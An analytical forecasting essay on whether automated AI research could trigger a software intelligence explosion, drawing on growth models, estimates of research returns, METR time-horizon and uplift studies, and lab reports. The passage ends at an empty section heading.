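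Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, based on several comparison classes. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Eleven big science and technology projects that eventually succeeded took a median of 75 years, though leaving out failed projects makes success look more likely. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that he thought the yearly chance for AGI should be below 1 in 130. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

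If the first-year chance is 1/N, his favoured version of the method gives m/(n+m+N−1) for the next m years. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For the seven years to the end of 2033, the results are:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 9% | 32% |
| 1 in 50 | 6% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

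The start date hardly matters in the lower rows, because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. A very low probability therefore has to come mainly from an initial belief that the problem was extremely hard.

But calendar years may be the wrong measure of effort, because AI now gets far more researchers and computing power in a year than it did in a decade of the last century. When Davidson counted researcher-years or growth in computing power instead, the probability rose by a factor of two to four, because so much of the total effort was still to come. He combined these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

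One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* thought the approach useless, because research has no clear "first trial" and the success of one wouldn't determine the chances of later ones. Davidson accepts that research doesn't consist of separate draws with a constant chance. He argues that his answers depend mostly on the choice of inputs, and that a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order gives similar results after a few decades. He also deliberately leaves out how capable current systems are. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, but by 2026 it could just as easily make them too low.

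The test question also requires more than Davidson's, because AGI alone would not satisfy parts B and C, but the extra weight for today's much greater research effort raises the probability. A starting probability of around 3% for all three parts together seems reasonable, and 1% or 10% would also be easy to defend.

That range still matters after a forecaster has looked at the evidence about AI itself. Suppose this evidence is ten times as likely if the answer will be yes as if it will be no. A starting probability of 1% would then rise to 9%, one of 3% to 24%, and one of 10% to 53%.

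## Modelling whether AI research can speed itself up

A starting probability of about 3% doesn't account for how AI research works, including whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Economists have an equation for this, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

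dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, a single number for how good the algorithms, data and code are, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research effort, which for now can mean the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software gets better.

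Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows down.

Full automation changes this because software quality then determines research effort. If better software halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues calculate that today's efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

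With E proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality speeds research up by a factor of 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and slows it down by a factor of 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, software quality still grows, but the growth rate falls.

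Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for a different quantity, 1+λ−β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt after full automation. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but the values usually differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5 as defined here and 1.25 in Ord's notation.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. When growth is steady, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If software quality doubled seven times while effort doubled five times, r was 1.4.

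Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI. They measured research effort by counting the distinct authors who had published papers in each subfield. Estimates of this kind measure software quality by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. Their central values for r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

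Tadepalli compares two of these estimates with other published figures. One comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and another from a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli's own estimate relies mainly on the cost of running a model at a fixed performance level, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives an r barely above 1.

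| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Counting authors is a crude way to measure effort. If the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and was growing faster, it understates the growth in effort and makes r look too high. Including too many fields can also distort the result.

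A bigger problem is that AI companies were buying enormous numbers of chips throughout the period, and some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have depended on those chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs but only slightly in small ones. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. If only this remainder counted, and research effort grew as fast as laboratory staff have grown recently, r would be about 0.1.

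That reading is extreme, because a new algorithm that works only at large scale could still be useful at the scale companies have already reached. The estimates leave out some sources of progress, such as improvements made after the main training run and better tools for the model to use, and including these could raise r. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realise. The figures support a guess that r is slightly above 1, though it is nearly as likely to be below 1 as above it.

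### How long the acceleration would take

Chan and colleagues give an example using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, an increase of about 31%. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

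They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. If we round up to nine doublings, the total time is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. Software quality is then 512 times what it was.

The same calculation works if r is below 1. If λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and nine doublings take about 75 months, compared with about 40 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Seventy-five months is still less than seven years, so automated research could improve software 512-fold within this window even as its progress slowed, though this would not be an explosion.

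These times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, which is uncertain. Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth implies a doubling time of about nine months, twice as long as Chan and colleagues assume.

| λ−β | Nine doublings if the first takes 4.5 months | Nine doublings if the first takes 9 months | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | 35 months | Over ten times the starting pace |
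| 0 | 40 months | 81 months | Unchanged |
| −0.2 | 75 months | 150 months | Under a third of the starting pace |

All these runs start from full automation, which has not happened. People still direct the research at every leading company and do much of it. If full automation came at the end of 2029, the 75-month run would not finish until 2036.

The example may underestimate the speed of progress because it assumes that research at the moment of full automation goes no faster than it does today, even though millions of AI researchers would by then have joined a few thousand human ones. If they immediately tripled the pace, the 17 months would shrink to about six and the 75 months to 25.

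It may also be too fast, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, and both Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, β is about 0.72. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17, so r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

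Tenfold software progress would also not immediately satisfy part A of the test question, which requires 36 months of overall AI progress within one year. Davidson and Houlden assume that only half of recent progress came from software and the other half from more computing power. Nine software doublings would equal about 40 months of software progress at today's rate, or 20 months of overall progress if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Reaching 36 months of overall progress would take sixteen software doublings in twelve months, a 65,000-fold improvement, or about thirteen doublings if the stock of chips kept growing as it has.

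Under the equation, the missing doublings in the 17-month example take less than two more months. For that to happen in reality, r would have to stay above 1 over a very large range of software quality, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical and computational limits must eventually push it below 1. If r fell below 1 soon after the ninth doubling, part A could still resolve no even though AI research had sped up dramatically.

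### Chips for experiments

The equation leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips does not, each researcher has fewer chips to test ideas on.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula with a parameter ρ (rho), which is negative when both inputs are needed. If ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights on thinking and experiments, the maximum speed-up is 2^(1/0.2), or 32-fold.

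A 30-fold ceiling would allow an intelligence explosion, but a slightly more negative ρ makes the ceiling much lower. Tadepalli uses a measure of substitution between research tasks that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.64. If the same value applied to thinking and experiments, the ceiling would be about threefold. Nobody has a good estimate of the right value. Tadepalli reports that figures from a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu range from no substitution to easy substitution.

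One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double and the feedback loop continues. The ceiling applies only while the number of useful experiments stays fixed.

But the number of informative experiments a company can run might stay fixed. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth as much computing power as a full training run for a leading model. More efficient software improves both, so the computing power for one training run is still enough for only a hundred such experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

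It is unclear whether they must. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and test. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and millions of AI researchers might learn to do so better. Some algorithmic advances also need no experiments. The objection about computing power seems stronger than the general point that ideas get harder to find, because the estimates of r already account for that point but come from years when computing power for experiments was growing.

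### Tasks left to people, and the difference between efficiency and intelligence

Full automation is a strong assumption. If AI does 90% of research and people do the rest, the human work may limit how fast research goes. If all the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, then even with unlimited AI labour, moving everyone onto the remaining 10% makes research only ten times as fast. The maximum speedup is higher if extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for the human ones. With Tadepalli's central value for substitution between tasks, it is about 370-fold.

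The ceiling rises as long as AI keeps taking over tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks of this kind do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their model includes both hardware and software advances, so it applies less directly when chips are fixed. Chan and colleagues say there is little evidence on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

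Tadepalli tries to measure the speed of automation using METR's time horizons. He took the lengths of 96 tasks that skilled people had completed and assumed that the remaining work in AI research has the same distribution of task lengths. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, and three doublings would leave about 7% of it. This method treats length as the only source of difficulty, so we can learn little from it about short decisions that require unusually good judgement, such as which project to cancel.

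Tadepalli also rejects the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given number of chips.

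In his model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Estimated returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above. In 37% of his simulations capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, while the reverse happens in only 7%.

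This suggests that new abilities are a poor guide to whether AI research will accelerate, though they attract most of the attention. How quickly a given ability becomes cheaper to use may matter more. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

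The model omits the chips used for experiments and counts only those that run AI researchers, so the previous objection still applies in full. It also never reaches full automation, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do as only a gain in efficiency.

Ord objects instead that if A measures how cheaply AI runs, the standard model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but not whether any of the systems become more intelligent. He regards the model as roughly a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more useful. Chan and colleagues agree that capability gains could be worth more than the model assumes.

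But extra efficiency might not produce general ability either. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current designs good at work that a computer cannot check. A company could therefore report large gains in efficiency while its models remained mediocre at tasks such as negotiating a contract.

### Limits on parallel research

Even equally good researchers can't always work in parallel. The standard equation partly accounts for this through λ, but it still allows any speed of progress if E is large enough. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&amp;D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds that implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

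AI research has similar limits. Many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips can run more experiments at once without making any of them finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need to divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn, which could be harder if they all think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

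He adds a quantity to the model that he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at once, from better simulators to software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

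New copies of an AI researcher start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AIs replace human researchers. He also says that human research has probably been limited more often by a shortage of researchers than by difficulty coordinating them. The historical estimates of r therefore contain almost no information about a coordination limit that might appear only with millions of researchers.

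Trammell proposes an experiment that could provide some evidence. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Until someone runs this experiment, his argument is a good reason to distrust the later part of the 17-month run, when the workforce is hundreds of times larger, but a weaker reason to doubt the first few doublings.

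### Generation time

By the end of the 17-month run, software quality doubles in about 16 days. If the equation continued to hold, all later doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit into less than two months, so software quality would grow without limit as it approached a fixed date (a vertical asymptote).

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose the quality of a company's AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month. This is faster than exponential growth, which has a constant rate, but AI quality is still finite on every future date. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, so a forecaster who used only that equation might wrongly infer from three months of rising growth rates that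 AI quality was approaching an asymptote.

The standard equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in rounds, each lasting one generation time. Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by a given date requires infinitely many rounds before then. That is impossible if every round takes at least some minimum time, no matter how large each gain is.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case where the rounds do get short enough. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over the work of improving them. Computers that are twice as fast do that work in half the time, so after the first two-year doubling, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years.

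In Ord's model, whether there is an asymptote depends almost entirely on how the generation time shrinks. If the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. If the rounds shortened quickly enough, AI quality would reach infinity in a finite time, even if each round made only a fixed improvement.

For AI, the obvious obstacle is that a training run takes three months or more. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Ord accepts that generation times could fall substantially, but thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions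 and tools, take seconds but change only a small part of what makes the system good at research. A loop that requires replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

Ord therefore expects an explosion to pass through several phases. The growth rate rises while AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth may continue at a high but steady rate, and it slows when the systems approach some other limit. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

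Part A doesn't require an asymptote, but the generation time still determines how much each generation would have to improve software. With chips held fixed, the sixteen software doublings in twelve months could come from four three-month generations that each improved software sixteenfold, or from twelve one-month generations that each improved it about two and a half times. At the pace in Chan and colleagues' example, software now improves about 1.6 times in three months. Ord recommends that leading companies report their generation times, which would help a forecaster more than another estimate of r from old data.

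## Measuring how strong the feedback loop is now

Until companies publish their generation times, outsiders have to judge the feedback loop indirectly. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. But Anthropic's computing power was also growing, and the loop is probably still too weak to keep accelerating without such growth.

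### Time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR has skilled people and AI systems attempt the same software tasks. It records how long the people take and estimates how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, so a system with a three-hour horizon would fail about half the tasks that take skilled people three hours.

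The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists the main results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates are closer to four months.

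The value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, though. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months at the low end of that interval and about two months at the high end. METR needs tasks that a system can't do to find that system's limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

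METR has since added harder tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take people far longer than the original tasks, and others are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of them useful. Designing such tests is part of AI research, so this failure is more relevant to the feedback loop than another success at coding would be.

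Even a reliable horizon can give a false impression of how fast AI is improving. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range, whereas the faster growth since then came where each doubling is harder. Correcting for difficulty therefore makes the recent acceleration look larger.

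### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Part A of the test question depends on the ECI, which Epoch AI says has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, in line with METR's recent figures. Both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

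The ECI shows little sign of recent acceleration. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a rate of about 16 points a year, and Part A requires 45.

Epoch AI can't score unreleased models, though. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. The ECI will therefore probably lag behind an acceleration by as long as companies hold back their best models. That lag could decide part A if an explosion began in 2033.

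### How much faster people work

AI that cannot do research alone may still help researchers work faster. The most convincing way to measure this uplift is a randomised trial, and METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects that they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

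METR then ran a larger trial, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, presumably ones where it helped a lot. METR decided to change the design because this kind of trial no longer works once people refuse to work without AI.

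Most other figures are self-reports, which the first trial showed to be unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, and a survey of Anthropic staff that gave roughly 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls in October 2026, put the uplift from the latest model as high as 12 times. METR considered those polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

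Counting lines of code avoids relying on self-assessment, but it is an imperfect measure of research speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has tried to work out what this implies for the speed of research. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still requires as much of that work. Even instant coding would then only double their output. An eightfold increase means that AI also sped up the other work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. A commenter on Kwa's post suggested that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model.

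### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that Claude now writes over 80% of the company's approved code and leads 26% of its research and development work. The first figure will soon stop being informative because it cannot rise much further, however good the models become. The second is more useful for forecasting, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and AI's share can rise without people doing any less. If AI lets a team run small experiments with almost no effort, the team may run thousands that it would once have skipped, which would raise AI's share.

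In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not claim that the system could choose what to study.

OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration*, reports that between March and October the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

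Naam, a technology writer, thinks these figures discredit forecasts that extend METR's trend. He calculates that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time only on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the tasks take nine minutes. The task lengths estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

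Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the time its own specialists need, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold.

His point about slow growth also depends on the success rate he chose. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. If October's success rate keeps falling with task length as it did between those two lengths, it would reach 23% on tasks a little over four times as long as in March. The task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time would then have doubled about every three months, as fast as METR's trend. So agents are improving quickly at long tasks that they usually fail, but only slowly becoming dependable on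 short ones. Occasional success may be valuable in research, where someone can try several times and keep the best result, but it is less useful when checking the result takes as long as doing the work.

The update also contains a better measure of uplift than most surveys provide. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply its output by about 1.7. The answers are still opinions, and researchers may have imagined losing their least useful colleagues. But people probably exaggerate less when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

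None of these figures measure whether AI can decide what is worth researching. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on questions from two then-unpublished AI papers, so the models could not have seen the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, though the pattern matches METR's finding about AI-designed tests. However, in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That comparison was about choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than choosing the project.

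### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold. It then invited METR to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff.

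METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

Together, those two numbers imply that AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. That is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, but the range of uncertainty extends well above and below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi. Anthropic's August statement was reasonable given the evidence then available, but nobody should now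 cite it as showing that AI has not doubled the pace.

The attribution to AI is harder to check than the acceleration itself. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on whether AI caused the acceleration, which is the part of the finding that matters most for the feedback loop.

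Naam offers two other explanations. Anthropic started behind its rivals, and a company that is catching up can move faster than the field for a while. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR disagrees, at least about computing power, and it is difficult to say who is right without the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase.

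The estimates have also been rising. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR gave 1.9 a few weeks later. All three describe roughly the same change in pace since late 2025, and METR's figure is higher than the second mainly because it includes newer unreleased models, so the increase is not good evidence of an accelerating trend. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A single change in pace at one company is too little evidence for that, although METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, a conclusion in which it had little confidence.

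For part A, Anthropic's pace would have to rise from about twice normal to three times normal, and the gain would have to show up in models that Epoch AI can test.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR's result does not settle whether AI progress would keep accelerating if chips and staff stopped growing. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power, but computing power still grew. Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer the question by multiplying three numbers. Under their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

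One measure of the feedback loop's strength is r, the return to research effort. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold. If we assume from this that research effort has also tripled each year, r is 1.

The condition also depends on how strongly capabilities respond to better software. Cunningham and colleagues compare models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them and find that 1% more computing power adds about 0.065 ECI points. They assume that 1% more efficient software has the same effect. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so 0.065 points is a gain of about 6.5%, and the number in the condition is 6.5.

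The remaining number is how much one more ECI point increases research effort. The product exceeds 1 only if this increase is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Suppose software becomes 1% more efficient and the ECI rises by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next improvement. If each point adds more than 15%, progress speeds up.

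The 6.5 figure is at least consistent with the recent trend. A tripling of software efficiency should add about 7 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another 9 or 10. The total of 16 or 17 is close to the 14 to 16 points that Epoch AI has observed.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence of any uplift, and Claude Opus 4.8. The 9% figure comes from assuming that AI now makes researchers four times as productive, since 16 successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by about four.

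The fourfold figure comes from the Anthropic staff survey, so the 9% inherits all its problems. Other estimates of uplift give very different results if they are spread over the same 16 points:

| Source of the uplift estimate | Total uplift | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | 2% to 4% |
| What OpenAI researchers would give up | About 1.7 times | 3% |
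| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | 9% |
| Anthropic's informal polls | Up to 12 times | Up to 17% |

Reaching 15% would take a total uplift of just over nine times, and only the polls that METR dismissed are high enough for that. Even the 9% is probably too high as an average. The fourfold survey answer was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the other half of the calculation uses Opus 4.8. More importantly, research effort depends on computing power for experiments as well as people's work. If people's work accounts for a third of the total, then under the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, a fourfold gain for researchers becomes a 1.6-fold gain in research effort, or about 3% per point.

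But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. Suppose the first ten points raised the uplift to only 1.5 times and the last six raised it to 4. Each of the last six would then have added nearly 18%, which is above the threshold, even though the average was still 9%. Nobody has measured the gain model by model, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

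The 15% threshold (1/6.5) also holds only if the return to research, r, is 1. If r were 1.9, near the top of the published central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. If r were 0.83, the estimate from computer chess, the threshold would be about 19%. The studies behind these estimates measure research effort differently, so the comparison is rough. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, rather than threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, and software progress hasn't kept up, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

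The assumption about software and computing power could also be wrong. Gundlach's experiments showed that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. If most improvements work only at that scale, better software would add fewer ECI points with a fixed stock of chips, and each point would have to raise research effort by more than 15%.

The feedback loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration without more chips and staff, but the evidence is too poor to rule out that it is strong enough. The gain per point also seems to be rising, so a measurement from early 2026 may already be out of date.

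### The data that would settle it

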